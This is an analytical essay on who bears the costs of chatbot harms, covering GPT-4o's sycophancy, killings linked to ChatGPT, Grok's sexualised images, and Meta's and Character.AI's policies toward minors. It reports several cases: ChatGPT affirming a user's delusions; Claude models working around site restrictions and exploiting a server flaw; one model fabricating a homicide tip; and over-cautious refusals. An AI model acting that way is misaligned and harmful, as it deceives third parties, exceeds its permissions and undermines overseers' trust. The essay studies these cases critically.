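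Was the retirement worth it? Suppose 100,000 people would each have paid $20 a month to keep this particular model. Losing it then costs them $24 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, the retirement has to prevent about five deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of other suffering. At the worldwide rate, nine of those 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o would be responsible for five of them. But people who insisted on keeping this model may have been at much higher risk than average. If their risk was ten times the usual one, there would be 90 deaths a year, and the retirement would need to prevent one in 18. (If 300,000 people used the model, both sides triple and the comparison stays the same.)

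That is plausible but far from certain, and any deaths caused by the loss would count against it. So the retirement may have been an overcorrection for the people still using GPT-4o in 2026. Leaving its sycophancy in place while it was the default model for hundreds of millions of people is much harder to defend.

### What stricter safeguards cost

Most safeguards are less drastic than withdrawing a model, but they affect more people. Suppose a filter detects 90% of the 1.2 million users who seem to be planning suicide, and wrongly interrupts 1% of everyone else. Each week it would interrupt 1.08 million people correctly and about 8 million needlessly. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need is a small nuisance, but refusing to go on talking is worse, especially for a person who has just worked up the courage to mention a dead parent or an old trauma.

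When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to switch a conversation on a sensitive subject to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This makes sense if the other model is safer, but a user attached to a particular model loses that companion just when the conversation becomes personal.

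Age checks make mistakes in both directions. OpenAI now predicts which users are under 18 in most markets. An adult mistaken for a child loses access to things that adults may have, while a child mistaken for an adult loses the protection. A correct result can also cause harm. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chat, after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that later research found the loss highly distressing for some users. Some of those shut out may have had no one else. Research announced in Surgo Health's *uneven risks and opportunities across youth AI engagement* (2026) found that 12% of young people with mental health struggles used generative AI for support, with mixed reactions. Hopelab considers such tools especially important to those who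 face barriers to ordinary care.

Do and colleagues tried to measure this kind of distress. They identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, and analysed Reddit posts from before and after each one. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. The increases tended to be larger when the change cut off more of the relationship. For several outcomes, they also tended to be larger when the company gave users little help with the transition.

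These results probably exaggerate the harm from a typical change, because the study included an event only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented backlash. Reddit posts also aren't clinical assessments. But the study suggests that the way a company makes a fix affects how much it harms users. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end, and companies can give such warnings at almost no expense.

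Making a chatbot less warm may harm users less than the protests suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them better as the weeks went by. But of those who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

### How large are the stakes?

The stakes of a defect are different from the stakes of the whole product. If ChatGPT comforts a million people and its flattery deepens the delusions of a thousand, the comfort excuses the flattery only if removing the flattery would also remove the comfort. OpenAI's improvements to GPT-5 and the success of the breakup chatbot suggest that the two can mostly be separated, although the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o suggests that this isn't true for some users.

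It isn't clear whether vulnerable users gain or lose from the product as a whole. If chatbots changed the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, which amounts to $3.6 billion if each death is valued at $5 million. No existing study comes close to ruling out an effect of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 10% change, a trial would need to follow about 18 million people in each arm for a year. A reasonable range for the net stakes therefore runs from a benefit of several billion dollars a year to a harm of several billion.

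The defect alone is more clearly harmful, since hardly anyone thinks that people in crisis benefit from having their delusions confirmed, but the size of the harm is still very uncertain. A low estimate assumes that harmful replies cause 150 serious breakdowns a year, half the number of cases that the Human Line Project had compiled. A high estimate assumes that they leave 5% of the 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, or 28,000 people, lastingly worse off. If each case costs $100,000 in treatment, lost work and suffering, the harm is between $15 million and $2.8 billion a year, before counting suicides or the milder effects on everyone else. The $100,000 figure is invented and the 5% is a guess. By far the largest uncertainty is how many of these people would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

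All of this is consistent with the trials that found almost no effect on average. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on 999 users in 1,000 but lowers the emotional health of the other one by three standard deviations. The average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues could not have distinguished that from zero, because their margin of error was more than 15 times as large. A trial of 2,000 people would include only about two users harmed this way, while a population of 800 million users would include 800,000.

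## Who pays when the injured person never used the system?

A chatbot's user can attack someone who has never used it. The victim has accepted no terms and has no subscription to cancel, so she can't stop using the product as a dissatisfied user can. Her losses are an externality, and they have consequences for the developer only if a court, a regulator or the press imposes them.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

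In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology manager, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy against him, and he posted videos of the conversations online. When he described how angry she got after he switched off a shared printer, ChatGPT compared her to someone protecting a surveillance device. When he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT said it believed him.

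Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and Sam Altman in California that December. The estate says that Adams never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son. It alleges that the chatbot deepened his belief that she was a threat, and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week before launch. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings and was still improving ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

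How much of this ChatGPT caused is still a matter of allegation. Soelberg had a long history of drinking and mental instability, and might have killed his mother anyway. The conversations he made public don't mention killing her, and the estate said when it sued that OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest. But his recordings show the chatbot endorsing his delusions, and OpenAI had known since the spring that GPT-4o was too sycophantic. The company may have known nothing about Soelberg himself, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

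The earlier estimate that such delusions cost between $15 million and $2.8 billion a year included only the deluded users. Adding one death like Adams's, valued at $5 million, would raise the low figure by a third.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

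OpenAI's misuse detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and the company had banned it. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to the police but had not done so. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm, represents the Adams estate, so it is hardly neutral, but it was summarising press reports. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral, and the company said the account had not met that threshold.

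After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. OpenAI has since acknowledged a second account, and its executive Ann O'Leary said the company would report the first account if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Altman apologised to the town. DW reported that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

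What ChatGPT itself did is much less clear. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot encouraged her or helped her plan. The failure may have been in how OpenAI handled a warning, not in the model. Banning a customer who breaks its rules deals with OpenAI's own problem but does very little for the people around that customer.

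A call might not have saved anyone, because the police already knew a good deal about the household. After the shooting, Canadian police said that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned.

OpenAI defended its threshold by saying that reporting users too readily could distress young people when officers turned up unannounced. That harm is real. Suppose that one in every 10,000 accounts reported under a looser rule belongs to someone who will kill eight people, and that a police visit prevents one such attack in four. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, 10,000 visits would be worth $10 million, or $1,000 each. Police time alone could use up much of that, and the visits would also frighten families. But if human reviewers can narrow the group to one in 1,000, each visit is worth $10,000, and the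 case for calling the police is much stronger. Some of the people who read Van Rootselaar's account evidently thought it belonged in a narrower group.

OpenAI set the threshold for calling the police, but the two possible mistakes don't harm it equally. A needless police visit upsets one of its customers and makes the others wonder who is reading their chats, while a missed attack harms strangers. A company that cared only about its own losses would therefore call the police too rarely, even if it estimated every probability correctly.

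Psychotherapists face a similar conflict. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously endangers another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if that means breaching confidentiality. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, OpenAI's reviewers had only text typed by a stranger. The comparison supports some duty to outsiders but doesn't settle the threshold for that duty.

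### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X as well as private questions. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photos by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, often directly below the originals.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them, it estimated, appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group hadn't seen the users' requests, so its total includes some pictures of people who don't exist or who had agreed.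 If only a tenth showed real people who had not consented, that would be about 300,000 images.

Many of the victims had accounts on X, but leaving would not have stopped anybody from uploading their photographs.

xAI had reason to expect this. Its own rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge had tried the "spicy" setting of its new video tool and received a topless Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

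Musk at first treated the bikini pictures as a joke. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to trace, but it also meant that they were paying customers. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. Five days later X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, including some where they had said the person had not consented.

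Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images. Within a few weeks, xAI introduced imperfect restrictions, and nothing suggests that these required a scientific advance. xAI could have tried them in August, and by January they couldn't retrieve the pictures that people had already copied.

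### A false murder tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July the model filled in the form, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page hadn't described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

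The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department then announced the incident shortly before Anthropic's report came out. In a statement to CBS News, the department said it did so for transparency (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

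Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other cases, and judges that those found so far "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic considered them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It described most of the new cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For example, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands on the server.

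The false tip was different because nobody had told Claude not to send it. The instructions quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

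The police thought the stakes were higher. They accepted that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. According to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, they said fabricated tips create risks even when a filter blocks them, because unsolved cases involve real families and active investigations.

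Anthropic is clearly right that this tip did little damage. Even if the filter had missed it, a human would have reviewed it before any detective followed it up, which might have taken an hour or two. But the damage was small partly because the police had paid for a spam filter and for staff to check tips, and Anthropic contributed nothing to either. The page was also a random choice, and a similar invention on a form for reporting a child in danger might have sent officers to someone's door.

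The police also have the stronger argument about the delay. For 72 days Anthropic couldn't have known that the impact was minimal, because it didn't know there had been an impact. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began searching its transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Learning in October that the harm was small doesn't justify having run agents on strangers' websites in July without adequate monitoring. Still, only nine days of the delay came after Anthropic knew. The police had not noticed the message among their spam, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the bad publicity by keeping quiet.

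Anthropic treated the problem as serious. It ended the process that had produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. It is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Anthropic tested new software for detecting and blocking these behaviours on the reported cases. The software stopped all of them, though known cases are easier to catch than new ones.

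Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* quotes Anthropic as not wanting to play down the findings, since the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful. Anthropic and the police nearly agree on this point. Both are judging what the defect could do, and the damage from a single tip is a poor measure of that.

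### Isn't the user responsible?

Musk's warning about illegal content put the responsibility on Grok's users, and there are strong arguments for doing so. A man who asks for a picture of a colleague undressed knows what he is doing, and Van Rootselaar chose to shoot children. Holding users responsible can also prevent harm, particularly when they know something the developer doesn't. A business that sends an AI agent to fill in forms knows which forms it has permission to submit, and will give more careful instructions if it has to pay for mistakes.

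Blaming the user doesn't by itself reduce the victim's loss. Suppose a sexualised image does $1,000 of harm to the woman it shows, and a filter could prevent it for $200, including the value of the harmless pictures it would block by mistake. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would install the filter. If a court puts 90% of the blame on the user, the developer's share falls to $100, so it no longer has a financial reason to install the filter, and the woman still suffers $1,000 of harm.

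This might not matter if the user expected to pay the other $900, because most people would then decide against it, but many users are anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. If one in 100 is caught, the expected penalty is $9. Soelberg and Van Rootselaar both killed themselves, so neither could be penalised afterwards. Soelberg's case is especially awkward for the objection because the defect allegedly damaged the judgement that would make him responsible.

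The social stakes of a defect fall if the user would have caused the same harm without it. If three-quarters of the people who used Grok to undress women would otherwise have used another app, the filter prevents only $250 of harm for each image it blocks, and is barely worth its $200 cost. Although software for making such pictures existed long before Grok, Grok probably created many images that nobody would otherwise have made, because it needed only a one-sentence request and published the result where the woman and her acquaintances would see it. A developer that says "the user did it" is disputing its share of the harm, but to show that the stakes are low, it needs evidence that the user would have done it anyway.

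Anthropic could not blame an outside user for the false tip, because it was running the model itself. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, addressed such cases after the news that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. "If your product does that, you are responsible", he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If a customer had given Claude the same task and instructions, the police would have received the same false tip, but Anthropic could have argued that the customer should have prohibited form submissions. Search Engine Journal noted that Anthropic's report announced no changes to web access in the products it sells to customers.

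## Did competition lead developers to accept these harms?

Evidence from inside a company can help show whether it acted out of fear of rivals or simply wanted more customers, but this evidence varies widely in quality. The best evidence is a document, meaning an internal record that a court has released or that the company admits is genuine. Testimony is a named insider's own account, under oath or not. Reporting is what journalists learn from people they don't name, and includes quotations from memos that outsiders can't read in full. An allegation is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and on its own proves nothing about motive.

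### OpenAI before the alarm

OpenAI began tracking its audience closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure. That month, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates on users and launched the one that performed best, known internally as HH, despite its testers' misgivings.

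OpenAI put usage ahead of its own staff's doubts when it chose HH, but a monopolist would also have wanted users to come back. ChatGPT gained more than 300 million weekly users between April and October 2025, and many of them had presumably never used a chatbot. A company can pursue that kind of growth without considering its rivals.

News reporting also provides some evidence that rivals mattered. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website that ranks models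 by visitors' votes on pairs of answers. That success encouraged engineers to keep using the method, although some staff warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model said that the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump".

OpenAI was therefore tracking both its LM Arena ranking and the count of daily users on its internal dashboards. A company can rise on LM Arena only if another falls, but OpenAI's daily user count could rise without any rival losing users. Training on users' preferences improved both measures, so we can't tell from the record of this period which one OpenAI cared about more.

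Lawyers for the victims say that competition led developers to accept these harms. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide. His parents' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". The family later added a claim that competitive pressure had led OpenAI to cut safety testing before GPT-4o's release, according to *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit*.

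Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. This defence responds to the claim that ChatGPT caused his death but does not address why OpenAI released GPT-4o when it did.

Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. In a statement carried in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the Texas attorney general blamed the harm on a quest "to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". Of these two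 motives, only winning the race depends on having competitors.

### Other explanations for OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI wasn't yet counting users in distress, so ignorance explains part of what happened. But the company had known about the risk for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger tested an earlier OpenAI model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, OpenAI's staff were arguing about Replika, which was using the company's technology for its companions. Some thought this was too risky, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted.

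OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited outside developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 it announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Competition may have lowered its standards, but OpenAI had also gained a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users and adopted a for-profit structure, and either change could have had the same effect. Employees were already making the argument from adult freedom two years before ChatGPT existed, so it can't be just an excuse that OpenAI invented under pressure from Google.

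Limited engineering capacity is a better excuse for the delay after April 2025 than for the launch. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June. The less validating GPT-5 followed in August, and an update that better recognised distress came in October. Six months is not obviously slow for changing a model that must also keep its other abilities. Before the launch, OpenAI already had other candidate versions that had scored well on intelligence and safety, so it could have avoided HH without building anything new.

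### Two code oranges and a code red

OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to grade how urgently it needs to improve its products, according to Quartz. It declared at least three such alerts in 2025 that bear on sycophancy or on competition:

| Alert | Main concern | Instructions to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Code orange, spring | Sycophancy | Put more resources into understanding and fixing it |
| Code orange, October | Competition and weak growth | Increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, among other goals |
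| Code red, December | Google's progress | Improve ChatGPT and put other projects on hold |

Outsiders know about these alerts through reporting, though several accounts agree on the main points. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned about the October alert from four employees who had access to OpenAI's internal messages. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

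This is the closest thing in OpenAI's record to direct evidence that competition led it to tolerate harm, because the same announcement contained both a complaint about a safer model and a warning about rivals. But the goals that employees described were about growth, which a company can pursue without making a safe product dangerous again, and nobody has reported an instruction to make the model less safe. That month, OpenAI also released its update to improve replies in mental health conversations.

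The December memo shows fear of rivals more clearly. Google had released its Gemini 3 model in November to wide praise, and Altman told staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", as Fortune (2025) reported. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, write that he postponed advertising and an expanded shopping service, which OpenAI was counting on for revenue. OpenAI would probably not have delayed two sources of income to make its chatbot more attractive if its customers had nowhere else to go. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking said that Altman compares new competitors to a pandemic, which a company has to fight at once.

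Few of OpenAI's customers had visibly left by then, so the fear was mostly about future losses. Kahn and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's website had about 6 billion visits in October and 5.84 billion in November. But November is a day shorter, which is enough to account for the drop. Visits to Gemini rose by 14% in the same month, to 1.35 billion, so Google was gaining ground even if ChatGPT was not yet losing much.

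OpenAI created part of the pressure itself. It had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and Schechner and colleagues report that it might not be able to pay for them if competitors kept gaining. Even a monopolist with bills like these would badly want more users. But OpenAI might have promised less money if it had not been trying to stay ahead.

The memo's most worrying instruction was to make "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of what using them better should achieve. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and imitate a user's tone. Some doctors suspect this feature worsened some users' mental health problems. So there is good reason to think fear of Google led OpenAI to take more of a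 risk it already understood.

A developer can take more risk without accepting a known harm. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on feedback, and a spokeswoman said that the company balanced feedback with expert review. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released later in December, gives this some support, because in February users who missed GPT-4o were complaining that the newer model was cold. But GPT-5.2 is a weak test of the memo's effect, since OpenAI had already been working on the model for months.

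Schechner and colleagues report that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, which seems to suggest competitive pressure. They don't say that the employees were worried about safety, however, and Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, told reporters that the release's timing had no direct connection with the code red.

### A fix that cost OpenAI users

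The best evidence against the competitive explanation is that OpenAI replaced its popular default model with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, while its rivals remained free to keep their models as flattering as they liked. If competition had forced developers to accept flattery, we would not expect OpenAI to have made this change.

OpenAI may not have foreseen how customers would react to the change. Altman said after the protests that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes him as seeming a bit surprised. If OpenAI expected customers to welcome the fix, making it doesn't show that the company was willing to lose them. Its response to the protests is better evidence. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users but kept GPT-5 as the default for everyone else, even after deciding that the safer model wasn't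 connecting with them.

The final withdrawal of GPT-4o, two months after the code red, is weaker evidence than it seems about whether competition led OpenAI to accept these harms. So few people still used the model that losing them all to a competitor would hardly have affected the company.

Anthropic's success also suggests that a developer can take sycophancy seriously and survive. It had a test for sycophancy years before OpenAI did, and by late 2025 it had 40% of the corporate market compared with OpenAI's 27%, according to an estimate that Kahn and colleagues cite. OpenAI disputes those figures, which come from an investor in Anthropic. Businesses that buy AI to write software have little use for flattery, so Anthropic's position is weak evidence of what a consumer chatbot would lose by being less agreeable.

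The pursuit of growth is enough to explain OpenAI's choices in the spring of 2025, and the record doesn't rule out that a monopolist would have made the same ones. From October, OpenAI almost certainly feared its rivals. That fear changed what the company worked on and probably made it more willing to take risks with user feedback, but there isn't yet good evidence that it led OpenAI to keep a harmful defect it would otherwise have fixed.

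OpenAI's public position fits the idea that it would accept stricter rules if its rivals had to follow them too. Responding to Texas's lawsuit, it asked for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. But it's easy to support rules that haven't been written yet, and a defendant would probably say this whatever it privately wanted.

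### Meta and the markets it missed

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation with its chatbots, to suit a business that sells advertising and admits users of all ages. At a hacker conference in 2023, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', and also more boring. Product managers told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that they were being too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

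Zuckerberg reportedly complained in the autumn of 2024 that managers were too slow to make the bots more human, and asked why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this", he said, according to employees familiar with his remarks. Meta denies that he resisted adding safeguards.

The remark about Snapchat and TikTok concerns competition, because other companies captured those markets first. A monopolist could take its time. But competition explains Meta's hurry much better than it explains the separate decision to give children access to romantic chatbots.

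In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which run to more than 200 pages and which Meta confirmed were genuine. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous. The passages included worked examples, which makes an oversight less likely, even in a document that long.

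The rules show what Meta permitted but not why. More about its reasons came out through a lawsuit by New Mexico. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that a judge ordered Meta in November 2025 to hand over records about its chatbots. The state made some of those records public in January 2026.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18, and its global head of safety agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the AI team's leaders had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

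The same records contain evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He wrote none of the messages the filing cites, so they all report his views second-hand. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking.

### Why Meta loosened its limits

Meta would presumably say that it was respecting adults. According to the February summary, Zuckerberg wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations and to frame the narrative around "choice and non-censorship". The word "narrative" leaves some doubt about whether this was his reason or how he planned to present it. Either way, respect for adults can't explain the refusal of parental controls, which take nothing away from adult users and would have given parents more choice.

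Ignorance does not plausibly explain Meta's conduct. Employees had written that the bot would break its rules within a few prompts even if a user said she was 13. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. If the testers were trying to provoke violations, that figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, but the tests still gave Meta evidence that its rules were failing. Senator Edward Markey had also written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, according to a later letter from his office.

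The engineering was not too difficult either. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta created a separate version of its main assistant that refused to go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. The change was imperfect and relied on the age users had given, but Meta made it before the article appeared in April 2025.

Meta also suggested that the stakes were low. A spokesman called the Journal's way of using the bots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The Journal's reporters had worked hard to get some of their results, and their tests can't show how often real children had such conversations. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had worried in an email that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". Meta went ahead even though Clegg had identified both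 the harm and the consequences for Meta.

The remaining question is whether Meta accepted these harms to grow or to keep up with rivals. Meta's staff had tried to interest people in using the bots for holiday plans and homework, but companionship remained the most common use. Restricting it would have made the product much less appealing even if no other company had made chatbots. The Journal's account also supports the growth explanation, since it describes the product leaders as comfortable with the balance they had struck between propriety and usage.

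Meta's largest rivals were also stricter. The Journal found that Meta alone among its top peers offered such a full range of romantic role-play, and that the free services of Google and OpenAI appeared not to allow some of what Meta allowed. Competition from those companies therefore doesn't easily explain why Meta's standard was lower than theirs. Small start-ups, however, were filling the app stores with companions that would produce sexual images and dialogue on request. Meta may have feared losing users to them, although none of the remarks attributed to Zuckerberg mentions these start-ups.

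Meta's later fixes don't show whether it had accepted the harms because of competition or simply neglected them. In late 2024, after safety staff had enlisted senior executives, Zuckerberg approved a ban on registered teenagers using bots that other users had created. More restrictions followed the Journal's article. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025, and Fortune (2026) credits that pressure with Meta's parental controls and its decision in January 2026 to pause teenagers' access to AI characters. Meta made these changes without waiting for a rule that bound its competitors, but public pressure can lead a company to fix harms it had accepted for competitive reasons as well as harms it had neglected.

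Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reports that New Mexico later won a jury trial against Meta. The jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law, a finding that doesn't depend on whether Meta feared its competitors.

Fear of missing another market probably explains why Meta hurried and why it first loosened its limits. Its failure to protect minors looks more like ordinary neglect. Zuckerberg seems to have wanted fewer restrictions than his staff proposed for his own reasons, and Meta went further than the large rivals it was supposedly racing. The documents support the conclusion about neglect better than the one about fear of missing a market, which rests mainly on what unnamed employees told one newspaper.

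### Character.AI's thinner record

Character.AI's case is the hardest to judge because the public evidence covers what the company did but little of what its executives thought. It added parental controls in December 2024, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In October 2025, it announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors and said it would first limit them to two hours a day. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company cited inquiries from regulators as one reason for the ban. The company also said it was going further than its peers.

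If competition had been the only reason Character.AI kept minors on its service, its decision to ban them on its own would be surprising. Teenagers who could no longer talk with invented characters there could look for another app. But by the time of the ban, the company was facing several lawsuits over harm to children. The ban shows that the combined pressure had become greater than the value of keeping those users, but it doesn't explain why Character.AI had kept them until then.

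The company can't claim that it was unaware of the harms for the whole period. In 2024 the BBC found characters on the site that imitated two dead British teenagers, one murdered and one who had killed herself. The lawsuits also alleged, among other things, that a bot had told a child that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Users create the characters, so finding every dangerous one is difficult, and limited capacity may explain why some remained online. But neither limited capacity to find them nor respect for adults' choices explains why the company didn't ban minors sooner, because the ban required only estimating users' ages and left adults free to continue.

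The remaining explanations are growth and fear of rivals, and the evidence doesn't favour either. Character.AI could have wanted to keep its teenage users because they might leave for a competitor, or just because they used the product. The ban and the company's explanation of it can't show which motive it had, but internal messages from the lawsuits might, as messages from New Mexico's lawsuit began to do for Meta.

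## Do lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity make developers pay?

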